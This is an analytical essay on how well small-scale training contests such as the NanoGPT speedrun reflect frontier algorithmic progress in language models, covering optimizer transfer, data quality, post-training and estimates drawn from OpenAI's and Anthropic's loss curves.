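The medium track tests the speedrun's methods as a package. The methods had produced a 14-fold gain on the small track, and Jordan's January 2025 entry used them to get a 12-fold gain on the larger model, so about 93 percent of the gain carried over on a logarithmic scale. But a single combined entry can't show which changes transferred, and a few harmful ones could be hidden among many useful ones.

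*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* concludes from loss curves in the contest's repository that the gains look similar at 1.5 billion parameters, twelve times the size of the small GPT-2, though they are slightly larger for the smaller model. The results for Muon are consistent with this. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, credit it with a 1.35-fold gain on the small model, a little more than the 1.26-fold gain that the official record times give. They also used it to train a model to the level of the largest GPT-2 in 10 hours on an eight-H100 server, for $175 of compute. AdamW took 13.3 hours, so the gain was 1.33-fold.

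Nanochat's rules require a change to work at several model depths, so testing across sizes is routine. In 2026 Karpathy applied changes found on a smaller nanochat model to a larger one. The changes came from autoresearch, a project in which an AI agent experiments on the training code. METR mentions the resulting speed-ups as an anecdotal example of an autonomous contribution to AI research. They are better evidence of transfer than another record at a fixed size, because the changes had to work on a model the agent had not tuned. But nanochat's first leaderboard entry used only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Success at that scale covers between one and two of the eight tenfold increases from 10^18 to 10^26 FLOP.

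### Techniques that failed, and the warning signs

The Sophia paper claimed a twofold speed-up over AdamW for its optimizer, which estimates how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. Wen and colleagues found no significant gain on models below half a billion parameters. The Sophia paper did tune AdamW's learning rate, avoiding the usual mistake of a poorly tuned baseline. But its code did not fully shuffle the training text, and this unusual set-up made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it would otherwise have been.

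The SOAP optimizer failed in a different way. It rotates each update into coordinates in which its parts are less correlated, then applies Adam. To save time, the original code recalculated the coordinates only every ten steps or so and left out the newest gradient. Khona and colleagues saw oscillations that eventually died down in a 621-million-parameter model, but the same delay made training diverge in an 8-billion-parameter model. Recalculating at every step with the newest gradient solved the problem, and an improved version then reached a slightly lower loss than Muon. SOAP still needs much more memory, so a developer may still choose Muon.

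Loss curves that cross during training are one warning sign for a claimed improvement. Wen and colleagues saw the losses of different optimizers cross several times as the learning rate fell towards the end of training, so an optimizer that leads halfway through may not lead at the end. A fair comparison uses complete runs, each with a learning-rate schedule planned for its full length.

One random seed, meaning one set of random starting parameters, is enough to detect large gains but not small ones. If the standard deviation between runs is again 0.0015, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.0021. At a loss of 3.28 and an exponent of 0.05, that is equivalent to about 1.3 percent of compute. One pair of runs could detect a 1.4-fold gain, but noise could easily produce a false gain of 1 percent or hide a real one. Many late speedrun records are gains of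 that size. Starting both methods from the same parameters, as *When Does Muon Actually Win?* did, can remove some of this noise.

A gain measured at only one size deserves the most caution. It may come from settings that happen to suit that size, and a fault like SOAP's can go unnoticed even in a stable run. Measuring at two or three sizes is much better, provided the researchers tune both methods at each size and use the largest run to test a prediction made beforehand. Most speedrun records have not been tested this way.

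## What frontier training includes that the contests leave out

Even if every technique kept its full gain at every model size, the speedrun would be an incomplete guide to frontier progress, because frontier developers work on many things that the contest's rules hold fixed. They choose their training text, spread training over thousands of processors and continue training after pretraining ends. Most of these differences make the speedrun understate frontier progress, but two make it overstate that progress. Some methods that succeed in a one-minute run fail in a long one, and developers hesitate to risk an expensive run on an unproven idea.

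### Better training text

Speedrun contestants must all train on the same stream of web pages. A frontier developer can filter out poor pages, pay experts to write new material or have an existing model generate it. Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that better data almost certainly improves the best models, since companies would not otherwise spend billions of dollars a year on work by human experts.

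Nanochat's leaderboard lets contestants change the training text, so it gives an idea of what the speedrun leaves out. In March 2026 contributors switched to ClimbMix, a dataset from NVIDIA, and the time to match GPT-2 fell from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. On a logarithmic scale, that change accounts for about three quarters of the progress in the leaderboard's first five weeks.

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* uses Karpathy's reproductions of GPT-2 to cover a longer period. Karpathy believes OpenAI trained the largest GPT-2 on 100 billion tokens, and Gundlach assumes the same for the smallest. Karpathy matched the largest model on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, with fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. That is a gain of 3 to 4 times. His reproduction of the smallest model needed fewer than 10 billion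 tokens, a gain of about 10 times. Multiplying the speedrun's roughly 30-fold gain by 10 gives a 300-fold gain over seven years, which raises the yearly gain from about 1.6 times to about 2.2 times.

Much of this extra gain may have little to do with text quality. OpenAI's dataset held roughly 11 billion tokens, so the original models probably trained on the same pages about ten times, while the reproductions trained mostly on fresh text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that up to four passes over a dataset are nearly as good as new text, but that further passes quickly become less useful. In the extreme case where passes after the fourth added nothing, the large model's gain from better text would shrink to about 1.4 times. The smallest GPT-2 would also have trained on about 800 tokens per parameter, forty times the Chinchilla ratio, so it probably learned little from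 the later part of its training.

The choice of test matters too, because FineWeb-Edu may resemble HellaSwag more than OpenAI's text did. Gundlach suspects that better text alone, with the amount held fixed, made training 2 to 4 times more efficient over the period. Combining this with the speedrun's gain gives a yearly rate of 1.8 to 2.0. The speedrun still understates progress, but by less than the headline rate of 2.2 suggests.

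Training a model on the output of a stronger one, often loosely called distillation, can also save a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) discusses models that learned from the output of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Without that output, they would have needed several times more pretraining compute to reach the same scores on GPQA, a test of science questions, and orders of magnitude more on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Gains that vary this much between tests are hard to express as one efficiency factor, but Epoch AI guesses that the saving across a broad range of abilities is several-fold. Distillation helps a developer who is catching up more than one at the frontier, because someone must first train the stronger model.

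### Learning more from scarce text

*Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*, by Kim, Kotha and colleagues, reports that developers' spending on pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3 percent. Speedrun contestants don't face this shortage. They have more text than they can use in a minute, so they look for methods that save time. A frontier developer may instead prefer a method that uses extra compute to get more out of each page.

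Kim and colleagues studied the extreme case, with only 200 million tokens and no limit on compute. Repeating the text and enlarging the model helped at first but eventually caused overfitting, meaning the model fitted its training text too closely and predicted new text less well. With weight decay up to about 30 times stronger than usual, the loss kept falling as the models grew. Averaging the predictions of an ensemble of separately trained models reduced the loss further.

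They then fitted curves to estimate the loss each recipe would approach with infinite compute, and calculated how much more text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss.

| Recipe with 200 million tokens | Estimated best loss | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1 |
| Stronger weight decay, ever larger model | 3.43 | 2.29 |
| Ever more, ever larger models in an ensemble | 3.17 | 5.17 |

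The 5.17-fold gain is an extrapolation. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each and used text 3.75 times as efficiently as the standard recipe. By the 6ND rule, it also took roughly 50 times as much compute as the best standard run. Multiplying such a gain by the speedrun's 31-fold gain would be a mistake, because the two measure savings of different resources.

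An ensemble of five models normally takes five times as much compute to run as one of its members. Distillation can avoid much of this extra compute. When the researchers trained a single 300-million-parameter model on the output of an eight-model ensemble, that model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement in loss.

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports an even larger gain from the contest that limits text instead of time, a tenfold improvement in data efficiency within a few weeks. An ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on 100 million tokens, matched a standard model trained on 1 billion tokens. As with the early speedrun records, some of this rapid progress probably came from starting with a plain baseline.

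It is less clear how much of this would hold at frontier scale, where developers train on trillions of tokens. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and found that the fitted curves for their recipes had nearly the same slope, which implies a constant gain in data efficiency. But in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters on a limited supply of text, which they repeated or paraphrased, and found that substituting compute for text became less effective as models and datasets grew. They did not study ensembles, so both results can be right.

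### Systems that make large models possible

Training a model with Adam commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, to hold the weights, the gradients and the optimizer's running averages. The smallest GPT-2 needs about 2 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80. A model with a trillion parameters needs 16 terabytes, the memory of 200 H100s, before the developer stores any intermediate results. A speedrun contestant doesn't need code that splits a model among processors, because the whole model fits on each one, but nobody could train the trillion-parameter model without such code.

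Gundlach describes much of this systems work as enabling rather than directly reducing costs. It lets a developer spend a much larger budget and reach a lower loss. Estimates of algorithmic progress in FLOP leave it out because it does not reduce the operations needed to reach a given loss.

Long context, the ability to work with a lot of text at once, is another example. When a transformer generates text, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory. A model with GPT-3's 96 layers and width of 12,288 would store about 4.7 megabytes per token, so a document of 100,000 tokens would fill the memory of about six H100s. Each layer has many attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention calculation, and multi-query attention makes them share one set of keys and values. With GPT-3's 96 heads per layer, this cuts the storage from about 470 gigabytes to about 5. The smallest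 GPT-2 reading 1,024 tokens needs only 38 megabytes without multi-query attention, so a contestant has no reason to accept a higher loss to reduce it.

Multi-query attention made models somewhat worse, but Byrnes recounts that later designs, including DeepSeek's, recovered most of the lost quality while keeping memory use low. A separate method, YaRN, lets a model trained mostly on short texts adapt to long ones with little further training. Byrnes considers these innovations very important but could not quantify their effect.

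Mixture-of-experts models are also poorly suited to small contests. They need enough memory for all the experts, even those a given token doesn't use, and fast connections between the processors that hold them. The saving in arithmetic is also largest in big training runs. Byrnes first estimated the gain at about 2 times, following Gundlach and colleagues, then raised it to perhaps 3 after a commenter pointed out refinements in DeepSeek's version that the Gundlach study had not discussed.

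The speedrun can overstate a method's value for long runs, because a contestant whose run ends after a minute doesn't have to deal with frequent hardware failures or with instability that appears only in large models. If each processor fails once in five years on average, a server of eight will run for over seven months between failures, but a cluster of 16,000 will have one about every 2.7 hours. Frontier developers therefore need training code that can recover quickly, and a method that complicates recovery may lose them more time than it saves. Some methods also become unstable only in large models, as Moonshot found with attention scores when training with Muon, and as Khona and colleagues found with SOAP.

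### Lower loss and more useful models

A speedrun ends when the model reaches the target loss, so the score doesn't include the compute needed to run the finished model. A frontier developer may generate trillions of tokens with its model. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts the same loss for a model with 50 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens and one with 25 billion parameters trained on 7.1 trillion. The smaller model takes about 8 percent more compute to train but half as much to generate each token, so it uses less compute overall after generating about 1.6 trillion tokens. Most developers with many users would therefore choose the smaller model, although a contestant who cared only about training compute would choose the larger one.

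Improvements in running models are therefore a separate kind of progress, which speedrun records don't measure. Byrnes accepts an estimate that the compute needed to run a model of a given quality falls about threefold a year, and attributes most of this to distilling large models into small ones.

Post-training is a larger omission. The table shows figures for OpenAI's models, taken from IT之家's account of Kaplan's article. The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

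| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, so better pretraining helped. But o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's models show a similar but smaller effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

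In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. If so, even a perfect record of pretraining efficiency would have missed most of that progress. The conclusion may go too far, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer in that time. If it did not correct for the change, longer tokens could have raised the measured loss and hidden some real improvement. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also credits reasoning models for an acceleration it found in three of four measures of capability.

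The omission may matter less for 2026. Cotra and Denain calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Pretraining is again contributing a good deal to progress, so a pretraining contest covers more of developers' work than it did in 2024.

Loss and usefulness can also diverge within pretraining. A change can lower the loss by improving predictions that no user cares about, as Brunborg's n-gram table did with stock phrases from advertisements. It can also make the model respond less well to fine-tuning, as Li and colleagues found for Muon after long pretraining. Conversely, adding mathematical text could make a model much better at mathematics without lowering its loss on ordinary web pages. How well loss tracks usefulness also depends heavily on the text used for scoring. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* warns that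 GPT-2's and GPT-3's predictions of code are a poor guide to their general ability, given what they trained on.

Loss is still a useful measure. Kaplan says it can predict a model's strength after pretraining, and Kim and colleagues' ensembles, designed only to lower loss, also did better on three tests of knowledge and reasoning. OpenAI argues that entirely new abilities emerge as loss falls. Its models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76 on OpenAI's own code. If new abilities do emerge this way, a method that lowers frontier loss could be worth more than its compute savings suggest. The speedrun cannot show which abilities a lower loss would bring, because its target is fixed at the level of a 2019 model.

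### The cost of a failed run

A failed attempt at a speedrun record wastes less than a dollar of processor time, so contestants can try almost anything. At the frontier, trying a new method can be a bad bet. Suppose a training run costs $100 million and a new method would save 5 percent. If the method failed only at the very end, the developer would have to pay for a second run with the old method, so the new one is worth trying only if its chance of failure is below 1 in 20. If engineers could detect the failure a quarter of the way through, the limit would rise to 1 in 6. For a saving of 1 percent, which is more than many late speedrun records achieved, the limit would be 1 in 26 even with early detection.

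Epoch AI suggests that developers with less compute are more willing to risk unproven methods because they need unusual efficiency to compete, while the largest developers may prefer proven ones because their failures are so expensive. The expense of failure doesn't fully explain the largest developers' caution, since the saving from a successful method grows with the size of the run just as the loss from a failure does. They would need some further reason, such as the danger that a delay would let a rival overtake them.

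The public history of Muon fits this account. Its best-known large users are Moonshot and Zhipu (the developer of GLM), Chinese companies with much less compute than OpenAI or Anthropic. But the largest developers rarely disclose their optimizers, so they may have adopted Muon or something better.

More compute also helps a developer reduce the risk by testing a method at several sizes before using it in the main run. Epoch AI notes that AI companies already use most of their compute for experiments, and that the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. It therefore doubts that developers with less compute find new methods faster overall.

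Developers' caution about new methods delays progress more than it lowers its long-run rate. If a developer adopted every useful method 18 months late, its methods would still improve at the same yearly rate. The speedrun would overstate that rate only if developers permanently rejected methods that would have worked for them. They are most likely to reject methods whose gains are small and hard to verify.

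Delays can also make frontier progress arrive in bursts. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposes, as a default hypothesis, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, starting with a model in about March 2026. OpenAI likewise attributes the sudden fall in its loss mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation. If research accumulates between large runs, a single year of frontier progress could look much slower or faster than the speedrun's, even when the underlying methods are improving at the same pace.

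## Estimating algorithmic progress at the frontier

Frontier developers don't compete in public contests, so outsiders have to estimate their algorithmic progress from research papers, benchmark scores, prices and, since November 2026, a few loss curves. Quoted rates range from under twofold to tenfold a year. Much of that spread comes from the methods' different definitions of progress.

Most of the methods rely on the idea of effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as

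effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

If a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, using methods four times as efficient as those of a reference year, the model's effective compute is 4 × 10^25 FLOP. If effective compute rises 12-fold in a year while actual compute rises fourfold, better methods account for the remaining factor of 3. Outsiders must estimate the growth in effective compute from the models' performance, and they must estimate the growth in actual compute too, because most developers keep it secret.

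### Matching an old result with less compute

The simplest method avoids both estimates. A researcher chooses a past result, trains newer models until they match it, and compares the number of operations:

yearly gain = (old FLOP / new FLOP)^(1/years)

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites the example of Hernandez and Brown (2020), who re-implemented popular open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. That is a factor of 1.7 a year, or a halving about every 15 months.

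The speedrun has the same design, with the smallest GPT-2 in place of AlexNet. Researchers can count the compute used by both the older and newer methods, so they don't have to guess how performance depends on scale. But the target stays the same while the best models improve. By 2019 the best classifiers were far more accurate than AlexNet, and a technique that helped mainly in large, accurate networks would have added little to the 44-fold gain.

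Ho and colleagues report a much faster rate from Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), who fitted a scaling law to published image classifiers and found that compute requirements halved every 9 months. Over seven years, that pace would give a gain of about 650-fold instead of 44-fold. The rates probably differ partly because the 2022 study covered models well above AlexNet's level, where newer methods may save more compute. Its estimates were also imprecise, with algorithms accounting for anywhere from 25 to 70 percent of the improvement in performance.

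### Fitting a trend to published losses

Ho and colleagues applied the statistical approach to language models published from 2012 to 2023. They collected results for more than 400 models from around 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. Only about 231 had all the necessary information: a publication date, the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and a loss on one of three standard texts. To stop a few papers from dominating the results, they used at most three models per paper, which removed about 50 more.

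They began with Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss and let both of its reducible terms shrink over time:

L = E + A·N^(−α)·e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + B·D^(−β)·e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, Y the publication date in years and Y₀ a reference date. The new constants, a and b, measure how quickly each term shrinks with publication date when N and D stay the same. If a is zero, for example, the parameter term is the same in 2023 as in 2012 for a given number of parameters.

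The time in which methods halve the parameters or the text needed for a given loss term depends on how a and b compare with the exponents:

T_N = (α / a) · ln 2

T_D = (β / b) · ln 2

Since compute is roughly 6ND, savings in parameters and text multiply. The halving time for compute is therefore

T_C = 1 / (1/T_N + 1/T_D)

Suppose, using invented values, that α is 0.1, a is 0.04, β is 0.05 and b is 0.03. A year of progress is then worth as much as making the model 1.49 (e^0.4) times larger and the training text 1.82 (e^0.6) times longer, which together take 2.7 times as much compute. The doubling times T_N, T_D and T_C are 20.8, 13.9 and 8.3 months.

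For the real data, the median halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain per year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Compounding makes the total far less certain than the yearly rate. Over 11 years, halving every 14 months gives a gain of about 700-fold, and halving every 5 months gives almost 90 million. The commonly quoted total of 22,000 corresponds to halving about every 9 months.

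The choice of formula also adds uncertainty. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions, fitting each to part of the data and testing its predictions on the rest. The version they chose explained about 91 percent of the variation in the held-out results. Versions with different kinds of scaling exponents, including exponents that change over time, explained between 88 and 91 percent. These data therefore aren't enough to determine whether new methods save the same proportion of compute at every budget or a larger proportion at larger budgets, which is what someone extrapolating from the speedrun most needs to know.

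### Separating compute from methods

Parker Whitfill objects that compute and algorithm quality rise together, which may have inflated the estimated total about tenfold. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so it is hard to separate the two effects with a regression.

A small error in that division can change the total tenfold. Suppose the best models' compute grew by a factor of 10^8 over the period and their effective compute by 10^8 × 22,000. If the true effect of compute on loss were 9 percent stronger than the fitted effect, the same fall in loss would need less growth in effective compute, and the part attributed to algorithms would shrink from a factor of 22,000 to about 2,100.

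Whether the regression overstates or understates algorithmic progress depends on who uses large amounts of compute. If researchers with efficient methods tend to publish small models, compute looks less useful than it is, and the regression overstates progress. If the developers with the most compute at any given date also have the best methods, some of the benefit of those methods looks like a benefit of compute, and the regression understates progress.

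A lower total would be closer to the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed from individual innovations. That reconstruction is also very uncertain, so the closer match only modestly supports Whitfill's objection.

Experiments can avoid the problem because a researcher can train models with old and new methods using the same compute. The speedrun does this at small scale. At frontier scale, an outsider would have to pay for the runs and know the developers' methods.

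### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Loss on old Wikipedia text is a poor measure of recent frontier models, partly because developers no longer report it. No single benchmark covers the whole period, because a test that separates this year's models may be too easy for next year's. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) observes that pretraining loss has remained a useful measure while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

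*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Anson Ho and another group of colleagues published in December 2025, handles this by placing models and tests on a common scale. A standard formula for this purpose is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and s describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 percent.

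Models that took two tests make it possible to place both tests on the same scale. Suppose model A scores 40 percent on an easy test and model B scores 70 percent. On a harder test, B scores 20 percent and model C scores 60 percent. With s equal to 1 for both tests, B is 1.25 units above A and C is 1.79 units above B. C is therefore about 3 units above A, although A and C never took the same test.

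To turn capability into an efficiency rate, the analyst also needs estimates of training compute. If capability rises by k units for each tenfold increase in compute and by g units a year at constant compute, then

yearly gain = 10^(g/k)

With invented values of 10 for k and 8 for g, the gain is 6.3-fold per year. The published estimate is about sixfold, more than twice the rate from Ho and colleagues' regression on losses.

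One reason for the higher rate is that benchmark scores include the effects of post-training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a common scale of this kind, rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change coming around April 2024. METR's time-horizon measure, which tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete, began rising 40 percent faster in October 2024.

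At about that time, developers used more reinforcement learning, models began to reason at length before answering, and users spent more compute on each answer. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, where a model has only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This may be because developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on working under such tight limits. If so, part of the faster progress on other benchmarks depended on giving models the time and tools to use their new skills.

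The index also combines developers whose progress sped up at different times. In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI, whose models then led the index. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their rate of progress also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, only later. If so, the second acceleration at the frontier would be a poor basis for predicting continued acceleration.

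### Falling prices

Another approach starts with what users pay for a given level of performance. The analyst finds the cheapest model that reached a certain benchmark score in each year, then removes the part of the price fall that came from cheaper hardware or smaller profit margins:

yearly gain = fall in price / (fall in hardware cost × fall in markup)

Suppose the price of reaching a given score falls sixfold in a year, while hardware becomes 1.4 times cheaper and competition reduces sellers' markup by a factor of 1.4. Better methods then account for the remaining factor of about 3. Byrnes accepts the same rate for the yearly fall in the compute needed to run a model of a given quality.

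Unlike training compute, prices are public, but profit margins usually are not. Studying models whose weights anyone can download limits this problem, because many companies can sell access to the same model and competition should keep the price fairly close to the cost of running it. The price per token can still mislead if a newer model generates ten times as many tokens before giving an answer, so a fair comparison uses the cost of completing the whole benchmark.

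More fundamentally, prices reflect the cost of running a model, which can fall without any improvement in training. If a developer switches to a model half the size and trains it for longer to reach the same loss, the price method would show a twofold gain, even though the developer discovered nothing and its training became slightly less efficient. Distillation can lower the price much further.

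### Similar rates, different quantities

Byrnes argues that rates like these may look similar but measure different things. A threefold yearly fall in running costs doesn't confirm a threefold yearly gain in pretraining efficiency, because a developer could achieve either without the other.

| Method | What stays constant | Yearly gain | What the rate includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AlexNet | Image-classification accuracy | 1.7 | Methods that help at a 2012 level of performance |
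| Regression on losses | Loss on standard texts | 2.7 | Pretraining methods and some gains from better text |
| Common benchmark scale | Capability score | About 6 | Pretraining, post-training, better text, distillation and longer reasoning |
| Prices | Benchmark score | About 3 | Smaller models, distillation and more efficient ways of running them |

Multiplying two of these rates would count some improvements twice. Better training text, for example, can lower the loss, raise benchmark scores and make a small model good enough to replace a large one.

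*What's going on with AI progress and trends as of 5/2025* (2025) guesses that overall algorithmic progress had been multiplying effective compute by about 4.5 a year, while progress measured purely by loss had been multiplying it by somewhat less than 3. It attributes the difference to developers shifting their attention from pretraining loss to reinforcement learning and better data, which can improve a model's usefulness much more than its loss. On those guesses, improvements that don't appear in the loss were worth at least another factor of 1.5 a year. The loss-based rate is the right comparison for the speedrun, whose methods cut FLOP by a factor of about 1.6 a year.

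*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* replies to Byrnes's low estimate of purely algorithmic gains by listing the methods that open developers have published, including Muon, new ways of rephrasing training text and several stages of reinforcement learning. It credits Muon alone with a gain of about 2x, which is higher than the 1.1x to 1.5x that most carefully tuned comparisons support.

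The reply's stronger evidence comes from families of models, including Gopher from 2021 and Cerebras-GPT from 2023. Each family used one training recipe at several sizes, so an analyst can plot performance against compute for each family and compare the compute needed to reach the same performance. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, the difference was more than tenfold without distillation or synthetic text. This comparison avoids the main weakness of Ho and colleagues' regression, because the models within a family differ in compute but not in method. But it covers only one test, and training text better matched to that test could explain part of the gain. Byrnes counts improvements in text separately from improvements in algorithms.

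### How developers can measure their own gains

A developer knows its own compute and methods, so it can calculate its algorithmic progress much more directly. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses at how companies do this and gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and a better one in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It then uses the scaling curve for its 2025 methods to calculate that they would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model. The efficiency gain is 10^26 / (3 × 10^25), or about 3.3.

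Davidson suspects that rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from calculations like this one. The rumoured gains would be hard to compare with the rates in the table, since a company could measure performance by loss, by benchmark scores after post-training or by an internal test.

The calculation overstates progress if the new methods work better at larger budgets. To remove this bias, the company could train a model with the 2026 methods and only the 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain at constant compute is a factor of 2.5 instead of 3.3. Davidson argues that the bias is modest because companies measure progress every few months or every year, and compute grows only a little in that time.

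The company never trained a 10^26 FLOP model with the 2025 methods, so it must still extrapolate its old scaling curve, but only by a factor of ten. If the old methods' loss fell 5 percent faster with compute than the company thought, the gain would be 3.0 instead of 3.3. This error is far smaller than the possible error in the 22,000-fold total.

Davidson asks AI companies to publish such data. A yearly gain at constant compute, with a clear measure of performance, would be the best frontier figure to compare with the speedrun's rate.

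### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI has released less complete data. It gives the losses of the company's models before post-training, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. In 2026 the loss of the company's models fell below 0.8, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

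The series covers 13 models. Cotra, Denain and their METR colleague Tom Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to it, leaving out OpenAI's latest internal model. The lines meet in February 2026, and the second is 7.1 times as steep as the first. The exact ratio is fragile because the analysts chose the break date to fit the same few points. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR gets ratios of about 4 to 10, depending on how it fits the trend.

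The possible tokenizer error that thezvi mentions could also affect the ratio. Suppose the tokens that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o in 2024 were 10 percent longer on average and OpenAI didn't correct for this. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would then equal 1.00 in the new tokens, so the improvement before 2026 would be larger than it appears, and the acceleration would shrink from sevenfold to about threefold. But a tokenizer change in 2024 can't explain the steep fall in 2026.

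Scoring models in bits per byte avoids this problem by dividing the total prediction error by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. Microsoft suggests using this measure for future comparisons between companies. It has already tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's sample, and the loss of 0.819 is directly comparable with OpenAI's figures because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer. That loss is close to the one for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

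According to thezvi, OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact. With a small sample, leakage is probably a greater danger than random variation in the choice of text. If later models trained on code that closely resembles a few of the test files, their losses could fall without a comparable improvement elsewhere. Random variation matters less because every model is tested on the same text, so an unusually hard passage raises all their losses. thezvi doubts that an artefact explains the acceleration but does not rule it out.

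### From falling loss to better methods

Even a perfectly measured loss curve doesn't give a rate of algorithmic progress. The analyst first has to convert the fall in loss into growth in effective compute, which depends on the irreducible loss E:

growth in effective compute = ((L_old − E) / (L_new − E))^(1/α)

OpenAI doesn't know the floor for its code sample. The table shows what the fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to a 2026 model's 0.76 would mean under different assumptions. It uses the exponent of 0.154 from Hoffmann and colleagues' models, although the true exponent for OpenAI's code may differ.

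| Assumed floor | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 19 |
| 0.65 | 270 |

The floor cannot be zero in practice, because nobody could predict every line of code with certainty. A floor above about 0.68 would contradict OpenAI's expectation of reaching that loss. Between those limits, the same two losses could reflect very different amounts of progress. If the floor is high, the 2026 acceleration is even sharper than the sevenfold change in slope suggests, because each further reduction in loss requires a larger proportional increase in effective compute.

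The analyst must then divide by the growth in actual training compute, which OpenAI has not published for these models. gw thinks the company applied its backlog of research and also made a few successively larger runs with computing capacity it already had. About five or six months passed between Spud, a model released around March, and the base model for GPT-6.2. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three or four months, so there was time for such a sequence. If gw is right, part of the steep fall in loss came from more compute, and the acceleration in methods was smaller than it appears.

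The flat part of the curve is equally ambiguous, because a developer can use better methods to reach the same loss with a smaller, cheaper model. If OpenAI did that, its efficiency rose even in the years when its models' loss barely changed.

Benchmark indices show no acceleration to match the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll describes a possible explanation from METR's researchers, who think models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use a long series of output tokens. If the main source of OpenAI's progress shifted from long reasoning to pretraining in 2026, total capability could have kept growing at a steady rate. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a research note that has had less review than its usual reports.

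### Anthropic's view of algorithms and compute

Anthropic published its loss curve in December 2026. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the preceding years. A large speedup at OpenAI and a milder one at Anthropic would fit the idea that some of OpenAI's speedup was a recovery from its earlier delays.

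Kaplan states in the article accompanying the curve that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. The main numerical evidence is that some of Anthropic's 2026 models advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, while GPT-4 took more than 10^25 in 2023. The comparison is between two companies, but it implies that a developer could lead the field in 2026 with less than ten times GPT-4's training compute, which is growth of about twofold a year. That increase in compute alone would not have produced such a large improvement in ability.

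Kaplan adds that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. This could bias estimates such as the sixfold yearly rate, because an analyst who overestimates the growth in compute will attribute too little progress to algorithms. Suppose outsiders thought a model had taken three times as much compute as it did, but were right about a model three years older. They would understate the yearly algorithmic gain by a factor of 1.44, so an estimated rate of 6 should have been 8.7. If they overestimated both models' compute by the same factor, the errors would cancel out.

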